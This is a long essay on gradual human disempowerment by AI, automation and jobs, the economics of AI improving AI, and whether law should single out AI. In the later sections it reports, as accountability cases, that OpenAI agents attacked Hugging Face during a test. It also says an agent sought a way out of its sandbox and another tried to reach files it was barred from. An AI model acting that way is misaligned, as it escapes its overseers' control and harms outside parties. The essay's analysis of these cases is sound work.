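A ruler might replace his helpers with AI so that nobody could refuse his orders. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could also lose control of their societies without anyone planning it or any machine seizing power. AI would become more competitive than people in one role after another, including making decisions, producing art and keeping people company. They think economies and governments have served people partly because they depended on people to run them. Without that dependence, much of the pressure to serve people would disappear.

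The US government, for example, has a practical interest in people being healthy, educated and employed, because individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue. If most of that revenue came instead from a few companies that ran AI systems, even officials who cared about children would have less financial reason to build schools and more to build power stations.

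Changes in one area could speed up changes in another. Companies with hardly any human staff could lobby for rules that suited them. AI systems would write more and more of what voters read, and officials would ask AI for advice on which laws to pass. Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions would serve human interests less and less, until people had no practical way to reverse the change.

Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of AI, doubts the economic part of this argument. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he accepts that people would stop earning wages, but says some would still own assets and could have extremely capable AI invest the income for them. He adds that these owners would be a small fraction of humanity, which is a large qualification. Suppose a nurse with $10,000 in shares loses a job that paid $60,000 a year. At a 5 percent return, her shares bring in $500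 a year. If AI made them ten times as profitable, they would bring in $5,000.

A government could tax the owners of AI and pay everyone else. That might leave people comfortable, but they would depend on the government more than they do now. Like pensioners, they couldn't earn the money themselves if the payments stopped.

A related objection is that owners of obedient AI systems would notice that they were losing control and change course. If they didn't, the objection goes, either the systems weren't really obedient or a few people had taken power from the rest, and both dangers are already familiar. The best answer is that competition could keep owners from changing course. A shipping company whose directors insisted on understanding every contract would lose business to one whose directors let AI sign them. The directors might all regret this, but none of them could stop it alone.

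People can also keep control in name after they have lost it in practice. The British tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king can't tell it what to do with the money. But his predecessors lost their power through open conflict. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688.

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out this sort of conflict. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and imagine a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He adds that people respond to what they believe is coming. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Fear of very powerful AI could similarly cause upheaval before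 anyone builds it, and Jedlička calls this upheaval a social singularity.

Some resistance has already begun. Local opposition led American developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

Jedlička is right that a forecast without opposition is unrealistic, but some kinds of opposition work only while people are needed. The strike against Kapp worked because he had no other train drivers. Residents who object to a data centre don't need that kind of leverage as long as courts and councils listen to them, but they too would have less influence over a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Resistance is therefore likely to be most effective early, when fewer people see a reason for it.

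### Workers and horses

How much bargaining power people keep depends on how much of the world's work AI takes over. Past automation took over some tasks and left others to people. About 40 percent of American workers were on farms in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent are now. Tractors and other farm machines caused much of this decline, but farmers' children could become mechanics, typists or nurses because the machines couldn't do those jobs.

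The horses on those farms had no such choice. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, the economist Wassily Leontief (1983) predicted that people would become less important in production, as horses had in farming before tractors replaced them.

Leontief had already explained why the usual productivity statistics could hide this. Suppose a district harvests 1,000 tons of wheat a year with 100 horses, or 10 tons per horse. Farmers then buy tractors and sell 90 of the horses. The harvest is now 100 tons per horse, so the horses look ten times as productive even though tractors are replacing them. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) made the same point about telephone operators. The number needed to handle a million long-distance calls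 had fallen from several thousand to a few dozen in thirty years. Calls per operator would keep rising as the company cut jobs, and would become infinite when it dismissed the last operator.

Leontief did not think people had to accept the horses' fate. He wrote that "human beings are not horses," because they can reason and vote. Between 1870 and the mid-1940s, the average working week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours to 42, so people had taken much of the benefit of machines as free time. But the week then stopped getting shorter, and he wanted the government to help shorten it again and to supplement workers' incomes. This plan assumes that votes still count after employers no longer need the voters' work, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

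So far his worry has been premature. About 99 million Americans had jobs in 1979, and about 160 million do now. Computers took over switchboards and ledgers, and people found other work that computers couldn't do.

The main disagreement is whether AI will eventually leave any work for people. The blog post *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, September 2026) argues that it won't. It assumes that AI can do everything better than a person, and that whoever does a job better ends up doing it. AI would then do all existing jobs and any new ones it creates.

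The proof is valid, but one of its assumptions is doubtful even if the machines are very capable. If computing power is scarce, AI will do the most valuable work and people may find jobs doing the rest. Economists call this comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre.

However, comparative advantage guarantees only that a person has something useful to do, not that it pays a living wage. Nobody will pay a secretary more than it costs to have a machine do the same typing. If that cost were 50 cents an hour, the secretary could have a job but couldn't live on the wage. Horses could pull a plough as well in 1950 as in 1900, but by 1950 their work was often worth less than their hay.

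People may also prefer to have some work done by other people. theahura accepts this but considers the demand tiny, comparing it to tourists' demand for hand-carved souvenirs. That seems to underestimate the demand for human nurses, priests and footballers. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and people still pay to watch human champions. But chess supports very few professionals, and a patient who preferred a human nurse might change her mind if a machine cost a tenth as much.

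It is harder to judge whether AI will become better at everything. theahura says that a developer can pay people to record themselves doing any task, then train the next model on the recordings. This should work well where the developer can collect many examples and tell good work from bad. It is less promising for tasks with few examples, such as handling the kind of crisis a diplomat faces once in a career.

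AI could cause a lot of trouble before it can do every task. Suppose it takes over 90 percent of the tasks in an accountant's job, so that one accountant can do the work of ten. If customers want ten times as much accounting, all ten keep their jobs. If they want the same amount, nine have to leave. Those nine can move to other work if it is available, as the farmer's children did, but if AI has taken most of that work too, their position is closer to that of the horses.

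### What has happened to jobs

The evidence on employment is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ivan Yotzov and others of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years. Because productivity would rise more than output, firms would need slightly fewer workers.

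Young people seem to be having a harder time. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, though they found no widespread job losses.

Both findings could be true. A firm with 1,000 employees can hire 20 fewer graduates without dismissing anyone. Its chief executive may not think of this as an effect of AI, though the graduates will notice that there are fewer jobs. But it is hard to separate AI from other reasons for hiring fewer beginners, such as high interest rates or too much hiring a few years earlier. We can't tell from these figures whether workers are like horses, because the figures might have looked much the same at the start of any large change in office work.

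### Tools that make better tools

AI research is a special kind of work because the better AI does it, the sooner AI might do everything else. People often call this *recursive self-improvement*, but the phrase causes confusion because some writers use it for any technology that helps improve itself. Cunningham and colleagues say that this could include almost every technology since the dawn of humanity. Machinists, for example, have used lathes for two centuries to make parts for better lathes.

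If AI can do the whole of a researcher's job, then each improvement to the AI also makes it a better researcher, and the company can make thousands of copies of it. A better lathe cut metal more accurately, but people still had to design the next one, and a factory that doubled its output of lathes did not get twice as many designers.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He left out the possibility that each improvement would be harder to find than the last. In that case, progress could slow down even if AI took over all AI research.

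### When does research speed itself up?

Economists describe this with an *idea production function*, which relates the pace of discovery to the effort put into it and to what people already know. One version, which builds on work by the economist Charles Jones, is

dA/dt = L^λ A^φ

Here A is the efficiency of AI algorithms. If A doubles, developers can reach the same ability with half the computing power. dA/dt is how fast A improves, and L is the amount of research labour. λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1, because researchers get in each other's way and repeat each other's work. With λ at 0.6, twice as many researchers produce improvements about 1.5 times as fast. φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect new ones. A high φ means past discoveries make new ones much easier to find.

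Steady percentage growth requires dA/dt to double whenever A doubles, just as savings at a constant interest rate earn twice as much when the balance doubles. With a fixed number of researchers, doubling A multiplies dA/dt by 2^φ, which is more than 2 only if φ is above 1. Studies of farming, semiconductors and other industries suggest that φ is well below 1, so those industries have had to keep adding researchers to maintain their growth.

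Now suppose AI does the research and L grows in proportion to A, because more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Replacing L with A gives A^λ × A^φ, or A^(λ + φ). Growth now speeds up if λ + φ is above 1, which is a much easier condition to satisfy.

If λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.2, they add up to 0.8. When A doubles, dA/dt then rises by a factor of only 2^0.8, or about 1.74, so the percentage growth rate falls. If φ is 0.6 instead, the total is 1.2, dA/dt rises by a factor of about 2.3, and the percentage growth rate rises. The table shows how long successive doublings of A would take if the first took a year.

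| Who does the research | φ | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | 0.2 | 1 year | 9 years | 147 years |
| A fixed number of people | 0.6 | 1 year | 3 years | 12 years |
| AI, with L growing like A | 0.2 | 1 year | 1.7 years | 3.5 years |
| AI, with L growing like A | 0.6 | 1 year | 7 months | 3.4 months |

In the last row, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that A would become infinite in less than eight years. That is impossible, so the formula must stop applying before then. But even a few years of such growth would be extraordinary.

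In the other AI row, φ is 0.2 and progress slows down even though people do none of the research. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor unaided. Even if he is right, progress could slow down as it does in this row, with no explosion.

### Waiting for chips

The formula counts only researchers and leaves out the large amount of computing power that AI researchers need for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments, and the rest went into final training runs.

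Suppose research effort depends equally on researchers and on computing power for experiments, so that a company has to quadruple either one to double the effort. If the number of chips stays the same, doubling the AI researchers raises research effort by only 41 percent, and the effective value of λ falls from 0.6 to 0.3. With φ = 0.6, the total is then 0.9, and the explosion in the last row of the table becomes a gradual slowdown.

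The limit could be tighter still if every useful idea needs a large experiment and all the chips are busy, because extra researchers would only wait for chips. L would then be effectively fixed, and growth would accelerate only if φ were above 1. Nobody knows how close this is to the truth. Two of Cunningham's co-authors had tried to estimate how far researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

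AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the work. If training a model takes two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI cuts what one of them needs to almost nothing, efficiency roughly doubles. It can then rise little further until somebody improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. From outside, the first months of a spurt might look the same as the beginning of an explosion.

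They also distinguish abilities that help with AI research from abilities that matter in the wider economy. AI could keep getting better at tasks whose answers a computer can check quickly, such as making a program run faster, while improving slowly at managing a hotel. The research loop could then accelerate without bringing theahura's jobless world much closer.

However, better algorithms can reduce the computing power that some experiments need. Better products also bring in money that companies spend on chips, so the supply of computing power can grow. This second feedback loop is slower because people have to build data centres and chip factories, and nearby residents may object.

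Each round of the loop also takes time, because a company has to train and test a better model before its researchers can use it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this delay separately from the size of the gain. If each round makes research 10 percent more productive, a round every six months makes research about 1.5 times as productive after two years, while a round every month makes it almost ten times as productive.

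### Is the loop sustaining itself?

AI probably can't yet sustain a loop in which better models speed up the research that improves them, according to a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. They estimate that a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. They also assume that 1 percent more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1 percent more efficient, since both have roughly tripled each year. The loop therefore sustains itself if a gain of 0.065 points is worth at least 1 percent more research effort, or about 15 percent per point.

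They compared this with the actual gains between two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well below the threshold of 15 percent. The engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive to reach it.

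The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. If the true figure is less than fourfold, the loop is further below the threshold.

But the result could easily change in the other direction too. One estimate in the paper puts algorithmic progress at ten times a year instead of three. If nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the 9 percent would exceed it. Research effort has probably grown faster recently as well, though, which would raise the threshold again. The 9 percent is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the latest models may contribute more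 per point. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calculation very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Most of the other evidence comes from the AI companies, which have the best data and an interest in how it looks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from writing code themselves, to copying short pieces from chatbots, to using agents that write whole files. The company also reports there that its engineers added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a bad measure of progress, since a good programmer often improves a program by deleting code.

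In September 2026, Anthropic published a more direct measure, reporting that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. The company has also reported finding no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

These two statements are consistent because the work that AI doesn't do limits the gain, as with the software releases. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. In practice Claude presumably helps with some of the rest, but it also takes time to do its own share and makes mistakes that somebody has to find. If AI's share kept rising, research speed would grow much faster than the share. At 90 percent, by the same calculation, research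 would go ten times as fast.

OpenAI's researchers are also using much more AI. A company chart reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, shows that the cost of the median researcher's use rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. Over 250 working days, that would be $150,000 a year, enough to pay another researcher in many laboratories. This spending shows that OpenAI expects the help to be worth a lot, but a company can spend money on research without learning much.

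Outsiders could settle more of this if companies published how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and AI assistance, as Cunningham and colleagues have asked. An experiment that gave similar teams different models would be better than any survey, but it would be expensive because some teams would have to work with the worse model.

Even if AI helped build its successors without causing an intelligence explosion, developers would have less time to find faults in each model before it helped build the next. Employees who could be replaced by AI would also have less power to object to what their company does. In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google, which needed those employees, decided not to renew the contract. If AI systems had been doing their work, Google could have ignored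 the letter. Judging by the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the systems might not have objected themselves.

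## Does AI need laws of its own?

If employees can no longer restrain AI companies, the law will have to do more to restrain them. Legislators can pass statutes about AI, or they can rely on *technology-neutral law*, which regulates a harm or an activity whatever technology people use. For example, legislators don't have to amend the law of murder when someone invents a new weapon.

Lawyers faced the same choice over the internet in the 1990s, when they argued about it by way of horses.

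### The law of the horse

In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996), a federal judge, told a conference of internet lawyers that their field wasn't really a subject of its own. He pointed out that courts decide many cases about horses, including sales, races, kicks and disputes with vets. But a student who read every case about kicks would still understand accident law poorly, because its principles come just as much from cases about other things. He advised lawyers to get the general rules right and then apply them to computers.

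He also thought lawyers' predictions about technology were usually wrong, and expected his own knowledge of computer networks to be out of date within five years. Courts had not even settled when a researcher could photocopy an article. Networks made copying even cheaper, which he thought might require more prosecutors but not different laws.

That last claim is too strong. A fall in cost can remove a protection that no law mentions, as cheap record-keeping did for shoppers' privacy. Easterbrook also had some ideas made specially for networks, such as a standard that would let every file carry its own copying terms. (And there is a law of the horse. By 1996 many American states had passed statutes that protect stables from lawsuits by injured riders.)

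The law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had been in the audience, replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that the internet could teach lawyers something about law in general. He argued that four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, prices and architecture (the way the physical world is built). On the internet, software takes the place of architecture. For example, a child who tries to buy pornography in a shop can't easily hide his age, so a law against selling it to him mostly works. Website operators in the 1990s couldn't tell whether a visitor was a child, so the same law failed online.

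But people had written the software and could change it. To keep children away from pornography, a government could push adults to carry digital identity cards, or it could have browsers signal only that the user was a child. Lessig preferred the browser signal because identity cards would let governments control much more than pornography. He also worried that governments could hide their choices in software. If a chat room admits only 23 people, most users will assume the limit is unavoidable, although someone chose it.

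Lessig's worry applies to chatbots too. When a chatbot declines to discuss an election, the user can't tell whether a law requires the refusal, the company prefers it, or the model is just bad at politics. A government that wanted less discussion of a subject could pressure a few developers, and voters might never find out.

### Railways, radios and robots

Almost any technology gets a few laws of its own, so AI statutes are weak evidence that AI is a special problem. Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, proposed a stricter test, under which a technology is exceptional if its arrival in ordinary life "requires a systematic change to the law or legal institutions" to preserve or, if necessary, replace an existing balance of values. Courts knew about negligence before railways, but railway accidents helped make it a standard measure of liability. Radio led the United States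 to create a commission in the 1920s that later became the Federal Communications Commission.

Calo thought robots would pass this test because they combine software with the ability to cause physical harm, they do things their makers didn't anticipate, and people treat them a little like other people. He suggested that accident law might have to rely less on whether anyone could have foreseen the injury, and that criminal law might need a minor offence for people who deploy a machine that then does something nobody intended.

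Calo's test and the comparison test both depend on whether existing remedies still work, but Calo's is harder to meet, because a problem can be specific to AI and still need only a small amendment to an old statute.

Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, admired Calo's paper but didn't think technologies have essential qualities that lawyers can list in advance. Thirty years earlier, people might have said that the essential quality of a mobile phone was that it made calls away from home. He argued that the important things are how people use a technology and which existing rules it upsets. Physical injury by robots stands out to lawyers partly because American judges and Congress had already limited liability for many harms that computers cause without touching anyone.

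Later events support Balkin on this point. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Calo about which machines need new rules. He tentatively finds existing law reasonably suited to self-driving cars and robots, but thinks the most advanced software needs a new system of governance. This change in ten years also supports Easterbrook's low opinion of predictions. Calo's test survives the objection because it can be reapplied whenever people start using the technology differently.

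### What counts as an AI system?

A statute about AI has to define AI. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, compares AI to what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family resemblance. Members of a family may look alike even though no single feature, such as the shape of the nose, is common to all of them. If AI is like this, any short definition will exclude some systems that are AI and include some that aren't.

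The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after people start using it, and has explicit or implicit objectives. It also "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions, which can affect its surroundings. Adapting is optional, and a great deal of software has some autonomy and an objective, so the definition distinguishes AI from other software mainly by its ability to infer. The Act's preamble says the definition should not cover systems based on rules written only by people.

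The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) try to explain which software counts as an AI system. The Commission approved a draft in February 2025 and adopted the guidelines that July. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. The guidelines count a spam filter trained on labelled emails as AI, but not ordinary spreadsheets, charts of past sales, or a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. They also exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores them by fixed rules, although a program of roughly that kind beat the world champion in 1997.

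The guidelines also count early medical diagnosis systems as AI because these systems reason from medical knowledge to a conclusion, even though experts supplied that knowledge. It is hard to say why searching for the best chess move is so different. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) finds no obvious logic behind the examples.

### The same grant, decided two ways

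Suppose a council gives grants to people in hardship. An official writes a rule that gives an applicant two points for rent arrears, one for having children at home and one for recently losing a job. Anyone with three or more points gets the grant. People wrote the whole rule, so a program that applies it is not an AI system under the Act.

A second council has a computer work out the points from 5,000 past decisions using *logistic regression*, the method behind the small spam filter described earlier. The computer happens to arrive at the same weights of 2, 1 and 1, with a starting score of −2.5. The formula turns each applicant's score into a percentage, and the council pays everyone above 50 percent. An applicant with arrears and children scores 0.5, or 62 percent, and is paid. An applicant with arrears alone scores −0.5, or 38 percent, and gets nothing. The two councils make the same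 decision about every possible applicant.

Under the Act's wording, the second council seems to have an AI system, because the computer derived the decision method from data. But the guidelines mention logistic regression among the well-established methods that fall outside the definition. They add that long use may indicate that a system does only "basic data processing", and statisticians have used logistic regression since at least the 1950s.

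The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) rejects this reading in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It argues that the exclusion covers only software that makes calculations run more efficiently, and that logistic regression is still AI when it helps to make decisions about people. It also argues that a method's age should be irrelevant. The ICCL seems right, since the guidelines count a trained spam filter as AI, and such a filter can be just logistic regression. The second council's system would then be high-risk, because the Act puts decisions about eligibility for public benefits in that category. Once the high-risk rules take effect, it would face extra duties that the first council's system would not.

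There is some sense in this, because learned weights can carry the prejudices of past officials without anybody choosing them. But anyone can read three weights, however the council got them. Inspection fails on large models because of their size, which the definition doesn't mention. An applicant who is unfairly turned down has the same complaint against either council.

The untidy border would matter more if every AI system had to meet heavy requirements. The Commission expects the vast majority to face none, because the Act's duties depend mainly on what people use a system for. Much of the Act therefore regulates particular uses, but only when they involve AI. For decisions about benefits, it could have dropped the AI condition and covered both councils.

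### Paying for the damage

Europe has also covered AI with a general law. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. The new version counts software, including AI, as a product. If the program in a heating system starts a fire, the family doesn't have to argue about whether the program learned its behaviour or followed written rules.

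The family still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. With a large model this could be hopeless, so the directive lets courts order companies to hand over evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise. These rules let courts handle cases about opaque models without anyone explaining how the models work, because part of the burden of proof moves to the company, which has the training data.

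However, the directive lets only individuals claim, and it doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination as such. Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI, nor could a woman rejected by a hiring model have used it against the company responsible. Both would have to rely on other laws, which the directive leaves in place.

The directive applies to products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A survey by the law firm Jones Day, *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that about a third of member states had published draft laws by June.

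The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people claim compensation for harm caused by carelessness with AI, for example by letting courts presume that the carelessness led to the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims whose losses fall outside the product directive must rely on each country's ordinary fault rules, and fault may be hard to prove when nobody can say what went wrong inside the model. The gap is smaller for discrimination at work, because EU equality law already requires an employer to justify itself once an applicant has produced facts that suggest discrimination.

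### What triggers American law?

The United States has no general AI statute, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices of any kind. In 2024 it brought a case against DoNotPay, a company that had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether its product worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC needed to know what the company had promised and whether it was true, and it would have had the same case if the product had not used AI.

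Some states have passed laws about the most advanced models, and a company can break these without hurting or deceiving anyone, just by failing to publish a plan or report an incident. California's applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

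| Law | What triggers it | Does it have to be AI? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Using AI for a listed purpose, such as deciding on benefits | Yes |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defective product that harms a person | No |
| FTC's general powers | An unfair or deceptive business practice | No |
| California's frontier AI law | Training a very large model; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Yes |
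| New York's RAISE Act | A large developer with a very large model | Yes |

Computation thresholds are easy to write into law, but they become outdated. Ball points out that many would have missed the first reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to a later stage of training. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers more companies, including small ones that can't afford the paperwork. He would rather regulate the companies that build the most advanced systems, whatever they build next. The revenue condition is a step in that direction, though it exempts a small company with a dangerous model.

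The thresholds also fit some dangers poorly. Models like the ones researchers used to design working viruses can take far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. AI laws could therefore miss the part of the biological threat that is most plausibly specific to AI.

### Is anyone to blame?

A deeper argument for special laws comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person could foresee and control what it did. If a machine keeps learning, neither its maker nor its operator can fully foresee or control what it does. Matthias concluded that we must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of what they do.

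It is true of a lot of AI that developers can't foresee the harm it will cause. Before 2025, a company that trained a chatbot on sloppy advice about car repairs could not have expected it to recommend robbing a bank. But researchers have since published that result, so a company that does the same thing today should at least ask its chatbot some questions about money before releasing it.

Law also holds people responsible for harm they neither foresaw nor controlled. A company pays for an accident its delivery driver causes, though no manager was driving. If a tiger escapes, its owner pays for the harm it does, however good the cage was. The company chose to send out the driver, the owner chose to keep the tiger, and both benefit from those choices. A developer likewise chooses to release a system it can't fully predict.

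A Canadian tribunal dealt with a small version of this problem in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars.

Moffatt had only one company to deal with. Balkin notes that when a robot injures someone, the possible defendants include its owner, its operator, the shop that sold it and the makers of its hardware and software. Any of them might have known that an accident was likely at some point without being able to foresee the one that happened. Liability without fault would solve that problem, but he warns that it could discourage useful inventions and may be wrong for criminal law, where a conviction is supposed to mean that someone did wrong.

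The person closest to an accident can also end up being held responsible for it. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged Rafaela Vasquez, the driver whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking and had supervised its drivers poorly.

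Matthias's responsibility gap is real for moral blame, since sometimes nobody did anything very wrong. It is much smaller for compensation, because a legislature can decide who pays without deciding who is to blame.

### Who went rogue?

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, many people called the agents rogue. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that this language helps the company. According to the paper, an investigator who starts by asking why the model behaved as it did will soon be treating the incident as an unforeseeable scientific mystery, so investigators should start with managers' decisions. The four writers, two of them former chief technologists at American consumer-protection agencies, describe the incident as a conventional failure of safeguards.

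Their best evidence is how long OpenAI took to respond. They count 64 days from the first warning sign the company noticed, on May 26, to July 29, when it found the last of the models still running. After linking its models to the attack, OpenAI took three days to shut down the research models and another two to stop training and inference. These were decisions or delays by people, and a court could judge them much as it would judge a chemical company that kept a leaking plant open.

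Nobody at OpenAI decided on the attack, so Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they write that a model's outputs are simply the result of human processes and decisions. The agents' behaviour also matters to the case against the company. Reasonable care depends on what you are looking after, so it would be negligent to keep tigers behind a fence built for sheep. To prove that OpenAI's precautions were too weak, an investigator would want to show what its models tended to do and how much of this the company knew.

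Sinha makes a broader complaint about metaphors in regulation. When a chatbot invents a court case, companies say it "hallucinated", which suggests a lapse in a mind that normally perceives the truth. But the model produces true and false sentences by the same process, so errors are part of how the product normally works. This matters in law because a seller who knows that a product regularly makes things up has a known risk to warn customers about.

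Sinha's own description of a language model as an engine that predicts text can also mislead. It is accurate but incomplete, and a regulator who relied on it might not expect an agent to spend days looking for a way out of a sandbox. Describing an agent as having goals helps predict such behaviour, but it should not be taken to mean that the agent should be held legally liable.

### Which duties should mention AI?

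Laws on fraud, discrimination and compensation hold whoever caused a harm responsible, so they rarely need to mention AI. In 2023, for example, a tutoring company called iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a case brought by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Its software had automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. News reports described this as the agency's first AI settlement, but an age limit is a very simple rule to program. Under a law that covered only AI, the company's best defence might have been that its software was too simple to count as AI.

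Such laws apply only after somebody has suffered, and they deter a company only up to what it can pay. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can lose no more than $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. It would save money by skipping a $100 million precaution that removed the risk entirely, even though the precaution would prevent expected damage of ten times its cost.

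Other dangerous industries pose the same problem, and governments deal with it by making companies take precautions in advance, such as checking an aircraft's wings before it carries passengers. But a government can't require advance tests of everything that might be dangerous, so it has to name the products, as it does with aircraft and medicines. A rule on testing AI models may therefore have to mention AI even if the reasoning behind it is old.

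Incident-reporting laws also need to name AI specifically if they are to cover near misses. American states already require companies to tell people when someone steals their personal data, whatever method the thief used. But when an OpenAI agent tried to break through to files it couldn't reach while filling in a spreadsheet, there was no outside victim, so a law that applies only when there is one would miss the incident. It happened two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and other developers could have learned from it.

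Even a law written specifically for AI can be too narrow. California requires developers to report loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, so that provision would not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking, not deception, so lawyers could dispute whether the attack would count.

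Legislators can make mistakes in both directions, and some mistakes are cheaper than others.

| Duty | If the law singles out AI needlessly | If the law fails to single out AI when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Compensate victims | Similar injuries get different treatment | Victims can't prove what went wrong |
| Don't defraud or discriminate | Simple software escapes | Regulators struggle to find the cause |
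| Report incidents | Extra paperwork; some useless reports | The same accident happens at several companies |
| Test before release | Delay; small developers give up; tests go out of date | An irreversible harm happens before anyone looks |

For compensation, fraud and discrimination, it is safer to keep the general law and adjust the burden of proof where AI is hard to inspect. A separate AI rule adds little in these areas and lets companies argue that their systems fall outside its definition of AI. Reporting is the easiest special duty to defend, because a needless report takes a company a few days' work and a legislature can repeal the rule. Legislators would also learn from the reports which tests are worth requiring.

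Compulsory testing is a harder choice. A poor test causes delay and gives the public a false sense of security, particularly when a model can detect that it is being tested. The case for requiring tests depends on how likely irreversible harm is, which is what people disagree about most. If legislators require tests, they should specify what developers must find out and let the method change, because a test written into a statute in 2026 may be useless by 2028.

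Lawmakers should also consider whether AI laws need to apply before a model is released. OpenAI had not released the main model in the attack on Hugging Face, which took place during a test. A law that applied only when a model went on sale would have come too late, and one that only demanded more testing could have made such an accident more likely. Biologists have long had rules for this situation. A laboratory that studies a dangerous virus has to control its air, waste and doors from the day the virus arrives, whether or not anyone plans to sell a vaccine.
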